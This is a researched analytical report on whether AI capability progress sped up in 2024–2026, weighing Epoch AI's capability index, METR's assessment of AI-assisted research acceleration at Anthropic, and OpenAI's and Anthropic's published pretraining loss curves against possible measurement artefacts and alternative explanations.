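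WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its scores best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained models for. Epoch AI also notes that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which might be too little to reveal a break.

Epoch AI calls its ranking an "approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test". To see how stable the ranking was, it removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the series at a time for the daily versions. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. In a series of 20 models or fewer, beating the winner in one trial is enough. The procedure shows whether the winner ranks first only because of one model. It gives no false-alarm rate, because nobody applied it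 to artificial series without a break, and successive cut-offs share most of their data, so their errors are not independent. The reasoning split also uses information that the other seven curves lack, since an analyst has to label every model as reasoning or not.

The agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because many of the same models appear in all of them. All three also lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI warns that AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

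### Time horizons and measurement error

Two sources of error could produce or hide a bend in the time-horizon trend. One is the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that doubling the horizon is much easier below about 30 minutes than above.

This strengthens the case for a speed-up. In the figures Epoch AI used, the record horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 30 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, mostly across the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult. It then rose to 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, across the range where longer tasks are much more difficult. Progress looked faster in the later period even though each doubling was harder, so the underlying ability must have sped up by more than the horizons did.

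The other source of error is the uncertainty in each horizon estimate. It is very large for Opus 4.5, whose interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The table shows how much the estimated doubling time depends on the models at either end.

| Stretch of record horizons | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (November 2019) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 6.2 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 7.8 months |
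| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 5.3 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.0 months |

Every combination of an earlier and a later row gives a speed-up, ranging from about 20% to almost 100%, so neither kind of error reverses the direction of the change. Epoch AI's figure of 40% is within that range but is only a rough guide to the size of the speed-up. The horizons alone aren't enough to distinguish a bend in October 2024 from a jump a month earlier.

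### Could reinforcement learning give a temporary boost?

If reasoning models caused the speed-up of 2024, it may have been temporary. Developers at first used very little compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it much faster than their total compute, but only until it made up a large share of the total.

Suppose, using invented figures, that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and each tenfold increase adds 10 points on the ECI. Pretraining then adds 6 points a year. Suppose also that a developer starts reinforcement learning with 1% as much compute as pretraining, increases reinforcement learning compute 40-fold a year, and gains 5 points from each tenfold increase. That adds 8 points a year, for a total of 14. After two years, reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining. If its compute can then grow only fourfold a year, it adds 3 points a year,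 and overall progress drops from 14 points a year to 9, even though neither kind of training has become less effective.

In a review of its 2025 work, Epoch AI recalled that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had said early that year that they could sustain their rate of scaling for only one or two more years. Popst, in an Alignment Forum comment, also suspected that methods starting from a low baseline had caused a temporary acceleration. Popst added that the rise in the ECI came at least 18 months before AI gave researchers useful help with their code, so that help can't have caused the 2024 speed-up.

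The developers estimated that the boost would run out between early 2026 and early 2027. Records on the ECI rose by 14.8 points a year from September 2024 to December 2025 and by 15.0 a year from then until June 2026, so no slowdown had appeared in the first half of that window. This doesn't show that the argument was wrong, because reinforcement learning may have had further to grow than developers expected, or its contribution may have faded just as something else, such as better base models, took over. The ECI can't distinguish between these possibilities because it measures only finished models.

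### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The claim of a later speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

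METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, the internal index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. It shares few benchmarks with the public index, so scores on the two are not directly comparable. These are METR's estimates of the rate of progress since October 2025, relative to the rate from March 2024 to October 2025:

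| Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR gives two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

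The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the speedup (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, the statistical interval for the ratio includes values well below 2.

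METR's tentative guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and that they think other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this attribution because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. At least one Anthropic researcher disagreed with METR and, according to dprkay (2026) in *dprkay's Shortform*, favoured a factor other than AI, which Anthropic also redacted. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest factor.

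Cotra calculated how much AI would have to help for METR's attribution to be right. Suppose better algorithms normally supply a share f of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If training compute keeps its old pace and overall progress doubles, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

(1 + f)/f

This is 3 if f is a half and 2.5 if f is two thirds, which agrees with Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Cotra also allowed for a somewhat smaller speed-up and put the required increase in labour at 4 to 9 times, or perhaps 10 times by now, since the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI multiplies their work by about 12. The two figures are close, but the first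 follows from assuming that AI caused the doubling, and the second is people's impression of their own productivity.

Figures from OpenAI seem harder to reconcile with such a large effect. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) cites data that OpenAI published in November 2026. Its researchers' token use had risen by about 900% since July and their lines of code about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that AI should help OpenAI about as much as Anthropic, because their models are fairly similar. The number of experiments is an imperfect measure, since researchers with better tools may choose better experiments instead of running more. Still, if a tenfold increase in labour left that number flat, almost all of its effect would have to come from better experiments.

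### Two companies, two dates

Splitting the ECI by company suggests another explanation. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argued that the industry's 2024 speed-up was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their trend also became about twice as steep. On this reading, each company doubled its speed once, rather than the whole industry doubling its speed twice. Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

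The scores in Epoch AI's table broadly support the dates. These are average rates between models that were the company's best at the time:

| Company | From | To | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 14.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 16.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 11.1 |
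| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 13.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22.4 |

OpenAI's change looks much larger than a doubling here because the series starts with GPT-4, whose score is doubtful. Anthropic's rate hardly changed in 2024 and rose by about 70% from late 2025. But Anthropic had already got a jump from reasoning early in 2025, which complicates the idea that these gains came late to the company. Its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was released in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor of four months earlier. The company's best score rose by only 5 points over the next seven months. For nostalgebraist's explanation to work, the steeper slope must have come from a later and larger round of reinforcement learning.

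A chart of the industry's best score can't show any of this, because it switches companies whenever the lead changes. In the invented example below, company A gains 8 points every year and company B gains 16.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Best score | Gain in best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 114 | 130 | |
| 1 | 138 | 130 | 138 | 8 |
| 2 | 146 | 146 | 146 | 8 |
| 3 | 154 | 162 | 162 | 16 |
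| 4 | 162 | 178 | 178 | 16 |

The best score bends sharply in year 2 because B catches up with A. Neither company has changed its pace, so an analyst looking for an event that year to explain the bend would find nothing. Tracking only the best score can also hide a bend. Anthropic sped up in late 2025 while its scores were still below OpenAI's, so the industry's best score did not reflect the change until Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026.

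Something similar happens with totals. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows that the combined revenue of AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it rose.

METR's main estimate avoids this problem because it uses only Anthropic's models. METR's dispute with nostalgebraist is about what caused the speed-up, and their accounts overlap, since METR also thinks that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also attributes part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for the same research effort. The cause matters most for forecasts, because a boost from reinforcement learning should fade once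 its compute stops growing unusually fast, while help from AI should increase as the models improve.

### A jump at Mythos

Anthropic's recent scores could also contain a jump. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 on 28 May 2026, and Fable 5, from the newer Mythos line, scored 162.5 twelve days later. If the last row of the company table stopped at Opus 4.8, Anthropic's rate since September 2025 would be 16.4 points a year, about a quarter faster than before, instead of 22.4. Most of the apparent speed-up in Anthropic's public scores therefore comes from Fable 5.

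In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with otherwise unchanged progress. But Mowshowitz argued that the internal models in METR's chart rule out this explanation, since adding recent models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump combined with a smaller change in slope is harder to rule out. dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's chart with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well. If the steeper slope began ten weeks after the jump, to give Mythos time to help with research, the factor was 1.69. Some internal models in the redrawn charts appear to be early versions of public ones, since they share a date and differ by less than 2 points, so these pairs add little independent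 evidence.

METR is confident that training compute did not speed up. This counts somewhat against a jump, because the obvious cause of a jump would be an unusually large run. But dprkay suggests that Mythos may have been on the normal compute trend while some of the later Opus models were below it. Compute could then explain the gap between the two lines even if its long-run growth did not increase. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has not published the compute.

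More data will only slowly separate the two accounts. On dprkay's reading of the chart, Anthropic's index now rises by about 29 points a year. METR's ratio of 1.9 would put the earlier rate at about 15 points a year, and a slope 1.63 times that would be about 25. After another year, the two forecasts would differ by about 4 points, not much more than the uncertainty of a single model's score on the public index. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's progress is now about twice as fast as before, but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026.

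### Claude Fable 5.2 as a one-run test

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, four days after METR's report. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with added safeguards. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174, a new record. This score allows a simple test of the trend since September 2024, using only records from before the release.

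Epoch AI's table lists 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Fable 5. A straight line through them rises by 14.2 points a year, and all 13 lie within 2.2 points of it. Extended to Fable 5.2's release date, the line predicts a score of 167.9. Fable 5.2 scored 6.1 points higher, equal to about five extra months of progress. The standard error of the prediction is 1.4 points, so a miss of 3.1 points is enough to reject the old trend at the 5% level. The 6.1-point miss also exceeds the 4.4-point threshold at the 1% level, which makes some allowance for people checking every new release.

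The score is uncertain. Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or about 3 points either way. If Fable 5.2's score is equally uncertain, and its error is independent of the others, the threshold at the 5% level rises to about 5 points, still below the 6.1-point miss. Revisions of the index add a little more doubt. Between two versions of the table, GPT-5.2's score rose from 152.0 to 153.3 while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 154.0 to 153.1. A revision would have to be several times larger than these to bring Fable 5.2 back to the line.

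So the industry's trend of 14 points a year very probably failed to predict this model's score. But OpenAI set ten of the 13 records behind that trend, and Anthropic set only one. A line through Anthropic's best models, from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5, rises by 19 points a year and predicts a score of 168.1. Fable 5.2 misses this prediction by almost as much, but the six models scatter more widely around their trend and the line is short, so the miss is below the 5% threshold of 7.6 points. By this test, Fable 5.2 does not prove that Anthropic sped up again after late 2025. It may have continued the company's existing trend, which shows up in the industry record only now because Anthropic has taken the lead.

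The score of OpenAI's newest model makes an explanation specific to Anthropic less likely. Epoch AI reported on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Two developers reaching about 174 in the same month is stronger evidence against the old trend than one doing so, because luck in a single training run can't explain both scores. But both models are at the top of the scale, where few benchmarks are still hard enough to tell strong models apart. If the index overestimates how hard those benchmarks are, both scores are too high.

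## Did OpenAI's pretraining loss break its trend in early 2026?

A finished model's score reflects both pretraining and post-training. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published 13 base-model losses, which reflect pretraining alone. All 13 were measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase, and their trend bends sharply downwards in 2026.

### The values

The table combines the figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with the model comparisons that Don't Worry About the Vase draws from the chart. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability of the true next token.

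| Model | Release | Loss (nats per token) | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | close to GPT-5.5 | |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 | |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 | |
| The model that began to produce major mathematical results | 2026 | about 0.76 | 47% |

The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in February 2026 and continued to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An unreleased internal model has an even lower loss. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the model assigns the typical true token a probability of about one half.

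OpenAI describes the 2026 fall in its pretraining loss as a steep acceleration. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also describes a remarkable acceleration in the chart.

### METR's hinge fit

Cotra and Denain fitted a hinge to pretraining loss by release date, leaving out the internal model. In this fit, loss falls by 0.022 nats a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 nats a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical true token therefore became about 2% more probable each year before the bend and about 17% more probable each year after it.

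Cotra and Denain point out that, under standard scaling laws, steady growth in effective compute should instead lower the loss by less each year. Something other than steady growth along a fixed scaling law must therefore explain OpenAI's curve.

The size of the bend is much less certain than its direction. METR now puts the ratio at roughly four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). The ratio is sensitive to the fit because the early slope is close to zero. If that slope were 0.032 instead of 0.022, the ratio would drop to 4.9, and if it were 0.012, the ratio would rise to 13.

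The early slope also describes the early data poorly. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, and the early fitted line takes over three and a half years to fall that far. The line averages that large initial drop with a long period in which the loss changed little.

OpenAI finished training GPT-3.5 in early 2022 and GPT-4 in August of that year. The loss fell by 0.08 between the two models in roughly half a year, or about 0.16 a year. OpenAI's base models had therefore already improved at the 2026 pace the last time the company moved to a much larger class of model.

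### Few base models after the bend

The second line depends on very few pretraining runs. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are clearly separate base models, because their losses differ by about 0.09 nats if both lie on the line. GPT-5.3 is less clear, because some forum users suspect that a late stage of GPT-5.2's pretraining went wrong and that OpenAI repaired it for GPT-5.3 instead of training a new base model from scratch. A cautious count is two separate base models after the breakpoint, and the true number is probably no more than three or four.

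With so few models, the last one largely determines the slope. The second line covers only about nine months, so an error of 0.02 nats in GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would change the later rate to about 0.13 or 0.18 nats a year, and its ratio to the earlier rate to about 6 or 8.

The evidence for a break falls short of the 5% threshold in a rough version of the earlier prediction test. GPT-6.2 Astra lies about 0.10 nats below the extended first line. The scatter around that line is about 0.03 nats, because the line cannot pass close to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 lies well below it. The miss is therefore about three times the scatter. The threshold would be 2.8 times the scatter with ten evenly spaced earlier runs, but it is 3.8 times with only six separate base models before the break. Searching for the best breakpoint raises it further. GPT-5.5 adds little evidence, because it came out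 so soon after the breakpoint that the two lines had barely separated.

So the series alone does not firmly reject a single straight line. But that result depends more on how well a line describes the series than on the fall itself, because most of the scatter comes from OpenAI's decisions about how large a model to train, which are hard to treat as random noise. GPT-4.5 was unusually large, and its loss dipped below the trend. The next releases returned to the trend because OpenAI built them on smaller base models. GPT-6.2 Astra could be a similar exception if OpenAI goes back to smaller models again.

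A single jump in early 2026 does not fit the data, because the loss kept falling between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Two jumps in a row would fit about as well as a new slope.

### Could the measurement have produced the bend?

During the series, OpenAI switched from the cl100k tokenizer, which has about 100,000 different tokens and was used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to o200k, which has about 200,000 and was introduced with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer cuts text into somewhat longer pieces, which increases the loss per token. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the chart may not correct for this change.

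Suppose o200k needs 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would then correspond to about 0.96 on the newer scale, and the apparent lack of progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would become an improvement of about 0.05. The early rate would rise from 0.022 to roughly 0.037 a year, and the ratio would fall from 7 to about 4. The bend would disappear only if o200k needed about a third fewer tokens. OpenAI's English example at the launch of GPT-4o went from 27 tokens to 24, a reduction of 11%. The tokenizer may therefore exaggerate the bend but is very unlikely to have created it. Measuring the loss per byte of text, as Magic does, would remove the problem.

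The held-out set is small, as OpenAI admits, but this matters less because every model predicts the same text. An unusually hard file raises all the losses and largely cancels out of the comparisons. For example, if the improvement from one model to another varies between files with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the average improvement over 50 files would have a standard error of 0.014 nats. The fall of about 0.12 nats since February would be over eight times that. The small differences between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would be much harder to measure, which is another reason to distrust the early slope. A small set could also overrepresent a few projects or programming habits, and adding more models to the chart would not reveal this.

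Toby Ord, whose scaling paradox came up in the dispute over GPT-4.5, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. One of his objections is that recent models are trained with more focus on code. A model trained on more code will predict code better even if it predicts other text no better. Patel and Han (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, where they trained models on datasets from different years. They considered the loss on a fixed text unusable for comparing those models and used ten benchmarks instead.

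Magic's measurements of open base models suggest how large this effect can be. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra have almost the same loss on private code, 0.202 and 0.203 bits per byte, but Nemotron's loss is 9% lower on worked solutions to mathematical problems. Magic estimates that its own recipe can match DeepSeek with 48 times less compute on code and 127 times less on mathematics. For Nemotron, the estimates are 47 times less on code and 15 times less on mathematics. Nemotron's advantage in mathematics is therefore equivalent to about an eightfold increase in compute, most likely because of a different data mix. OpenAI's loss fell by about 13% between February and November 2026, so a shift towards code could account for a large part of that.

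Ivanov tested Ord's objection on 19 open-weight reasoning models, using text newer than any of their training data. Losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix correlated strongly, and Ivanov concluded that the choice of text matters little. This makes it less likely that the apparent break is purely an artefact of the test text. But the models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and such large differences in size make losses on all kinds of text move together. Each of the three categories also combined three datasets, and single datasets did not always correlate as well. This matters because OpenAI's test text comes from a single company's codebase.

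Another risk is that OpenAI's models helped write some of the test code, which could make it easy for later models to predict because their training data included similar code. GPT-4.5, whose training data ended in October 2023, predicted the test code about as well as GPT-5.5, which is some evidence against a large effect up to April 2026. Nobody has published a comparable check for GPT-6.2 Astra, which accounts for most of the later fall in loss.

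The last possible source of error is the horizontal axis, which shows release dates for released models and, as Raschka's caption indicates, evaluation dates for the others. GPT-4 came out seven months after OpenAI finished training it. The model codenamed Spud in March 2026 was probably the base of GPT-5.5, which came out about a month later. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, while the releases of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra were seven months apart. Plotting the models by training date would therefore lengthen the slow period and shorten the fast one, making the bend slightly sharper.

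Release dates also distort the flat stretch because several products built on one old base model appear as separate points at the same height, which look like repeated attempts that brought no progress. OpenAI did this to some extent, since Lorica gives GPT-4o and o3 roughly the same pretraining loss. A chart of training runs would show a gap in place of part of the plateau.

### What could have lowered the loss

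If most of the fall is real, several causes are still possible. They have different implications for the loss at a given amount of compute and for the pace of progress after 2026.

| Explanation | Loss at a given amount of compute | Pace after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI resumed scaling up after a lull | Follows the old curve | Slows once OpenAI has caught up |
| OpenAI applied stored-up research all at once | Drops once | Returns to the old rate |
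| Research has sped up, perhaps with help from AI | Keeps dropping faster than before | Stays high or rises |
| The training data are better | Drops on most kinds of text | Depends on how much more good data OpenAI can find or make |
| The training data contain more code | Drops on code and much less elsewhere | Slows once the share of code stops rising |
| The measurement is at fault | Does not change | The bend disappears on a better test |

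gw's account, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up quickly, combines the first two explanations. gw calls it "the null hypothesis to beat". The timing fits. Spud appeared around March 2026, next to METR's breakpoint, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one more before GPT-6.2. gw thinks METR made a mistake by leaving this explanation out of its post, and that its main chart invites readers to conclude too much.

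OpenAI did train a much larger model in 2024, GPT-4.5, so for the account to hold, "failed to scale up" has to mean that the company could not make a model of that size good and cheap enough to build its products on. That reading is reasonable, given how quickly OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5. But gw's evidence for the lull is a remark by OpenAI's president and what gw calls common knowledge, and gw does not claim to be certain of the account.

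It also has to explain the size of the fall. If the loss was near 0.90 in February, the second line puts GPT-6.2 Astra near 0.78. Magic's own runs give a rough idea of how much effective compute this takes on code:

| Step in Magic's training compute (approximate FLOP) | Fall in loss on private code | Effective compute for OpenAI's 13% fall at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 to 10^22 | 10% | 25× |
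| 10^22 to 10^23 | 9% | 33× |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | 4% | over 3,000× |

gw's explanation works easily at the rates in the first two rows. Ho and colleagues estimated that research improves efficiency 2.7-fold a year, or about sevenfold over two years. Patel and Han found a slower rate for public recipes, a 44-fold gain from 2019 to 2025, which is about 3.5-fold over two years. Training compute would then need to grow only three- to ninefold, which would take less than two years if it normally grows fourfold a year.

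At the rate in the last row, catching up would not have been nearly enough, and OpenAI would have needed a major improvement in its recipe or data. But that row covers a single small step, which is weak evidence about how OpenAI's models scale, even though it might seem the most relevant row because frontier runs are larger than any of Magic's.

The unknown loss floor adds more uncertainty, and Larsen and colleagues list it among the difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. If the reducible loss fell with the 0.155 exponent from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a drop from 0.90 to 0.78 would take about 4 times the effective compute with a floor of 0.3, 10 times with a floor of 0.5, and 68 times with a floor of 0.65. For most of this range, gw's explanation is sufficient. It should be the default because it relies on causes that outsiders had already identified and doesn't require a change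 in how models respond to scale.

The effects of resumed scaling and stored-up research may also be hard to tell apart in principle. Patel and Han argue that better architectures and training methods were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable, since big runs otherwise become unstable or run out of memory. If OpenAI's research in 2024 and 2025 solved such problems, it would have lowered the loss only once the company did a larger run. That research would be an extreme case of the recipes discussed earlier whose value grows with scale.

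Better data could also have contributed. In Patel and Han's experiments, which went up to 10^19 FLOP, newer datasets improved compute efficiency 12-fold over the six years and newer model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. They doubt that careful selection helps large models as much, since a large model has room for lower-quality text and performs worse if strict filtering makes it train on the same text dozens of times. Raschka expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include. That decision would improve the loss on OpenAI's test whether or not the model became better at anything else.

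The most consequential explanation is that AI has sped up pretraining research. Davidson infers from METR's study of Anthropic that additional AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress there, and that a shortage of compute for experiments has not held it back. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, notes that automated researchers could test many data improvements by trial and error.

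The timing is evidence against AI having caused the bend. dprkay guesses that better algorithms take three to six months longer to show up in pretraining than in post-training. If that is right, any AI help behind a bend in February would have to date from well into 2025, when models were much weaker. The roughly tenfold increase in OpenAI researchers' use of AI tokens came after July 2026, too late for GPT-5.5. Pachocki also expects the burst of AI-driven pretraining discoveries to come in the future, possibly "as soon as 2027". AI could still have contributed to the later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the internal model.

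The forecast depends heavily on which explanation is right. If the rate since February continues from GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss would reach 0.70 around May 2027. If 2026 made up for a lull, the average rate since GPT-4 is a better guide. The loss fell by about 0.13 in the 44 months from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, or 0.035 a year, and at that rate it would reach 0.70 in early 2029. Both dates may be somewhat late, because the internal model's loss is already lower than the loss both forecasts start from.

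### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026. Techkoll reports that METR updated its post on OpenAI to say that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of this difference to the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was relatively flat while Anthropic's kept falling.

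The two loss curves are not directly comparable because the companies used different test text. Loss has a different floor on each text and falls at a different rate with more training, so 0.1 nats on OpenAI's code and 0.1 nats on Anthropic's text represent different amounts of progress. Converting both series to bits per byte would remove any effect of different tokenizers, but not the effect of different text. Comparing the ratio of each company's later slope to its earlier one is also unreliable, because loss falls more slowly near its floor for the same gain in effective compute.

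A cause that affected the whole field, such as AI tools that all leading developers use, should have bent both OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves in 2026. OpenAI's curve started flatter and bent more clearly, which suggests that much of the bend came from the company's own lull, as gw argues. A milder speed-up at Anthropic would be harder to explain this way, because Anthropic's loss had not stalled and METR is confident that the company's training compute did not start growing faster. If Anthropic's speed-up is real, better recipes or data are the most likely causes, and its gentler curve is better evidence of faster pretraining research than OpenAI's steep one.

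## Why can loss bend when capability scores do not?

If OpenAI's base models began to improve faster in February 2026, its finished models should have done the same soon afterwards. Techkoll reports that METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich found no break at that time in two capability indices, ECI and the METR Capability Index (MCI). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the MCI. In 2024, by contrast, capability scores began rising faster while OpenAI's loss hardly moved.

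METR's time-horizon chart is little help with the 2026 mismatch. Its last point, according to Nguyen and Fithian, is Claude Mythos in May 2026, only three months after the loss began falling quickly.

### Three models with nearly the same loss

The clearest evidence on the 2024 mismatch is a comparison that Kaplan published with Anthropic's loss curve. The table's losses and scores come from a Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and the last column gives Epoch AI's public scores for the same models.

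| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code (nats) | Score in Kaplan's comparison | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | about 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

The summary labels Kaplan's scores AECI, the internal Anthropic index that METR used. The two indices are not strictly comparable, but they show similar gains from GPT-4o to o3, with 22 points on one and about 18 on the other.

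Most public comparisons cannot isolate the effect of post-training, because developers usually change the base model at the same time. GPT-4o and o3 are an exception because their base models were almost equally good. o3's loss was only 0.002 nats lower than GPT-4o's, but its score was 22 points higher. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. Even if the better base model accounted for all 10 of those points, at that rate o3's 0.002-nat advantage would explain less than one of its 22. Nearly all of o3's gain must therefore have come after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same effect, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at about the same loss.

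Equal loss on OpenAI's code does not prove that the base models were identical, since two models could have the same loss on code but different losses on chemistry. The comparison also combines two changes made after pretraining. Reinforcement learning trained o1 and o3 to reason at length, and both used far more computation on each question than GPT-4o did. Kaplan chose these cases to argue against limits based on loss alone, so they show how far scores can move at a fixed loss, but the typical effect is probably smaller. For open-weight reasoning models, Ivanov found that scores at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the overall trend.

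### METR's output-token hypothesis

Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December 2026. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can do more by writing out more reasoning. In their view, models differ both in base-model loss and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so improving either can raise the score. Loss captures only the first, because the model must predict the next token of an existing text without writing out any reasoning first.

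The note documents the mismatch, but the explanation is a hypothesis. METR's notes are unfinished work, reviewed less than its research reports, and they don't necessarily represent the organisation's view. According to the note, the balance between the two factors has also varied among OpenAI's models over time.

Other work suggests that two models with the same loss could get very different benefits from a larger token budget. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that base-model loss correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without written reasoning. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models stop benefiting from extra computation once they use as much as they ever did on a single training task, while some recent models keep improving well beyond that point.

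*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested one family of reasoning models on four classes of arithmetic and algorithmic problems. Larger models solved harder problems, with diminishing returns, but the number of tokens they needed for a problem of a given size did not change systematically with model size. METR's hypothesis is about how much a model gains from more tokens rather than how many it needs, but the result is still evidence that a bigger base model does not automatically make better use of its tokens.

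### How much should the scores have risen?

The hypothesis fits 2024 easily, because OpenAI's models learned to use many more tokens while their base models stayed about the same. For 2026 it requires a coincidence, because if base models suddenly improved faster while the index kept its old pace, progress in everything else must have slowed at the same time.

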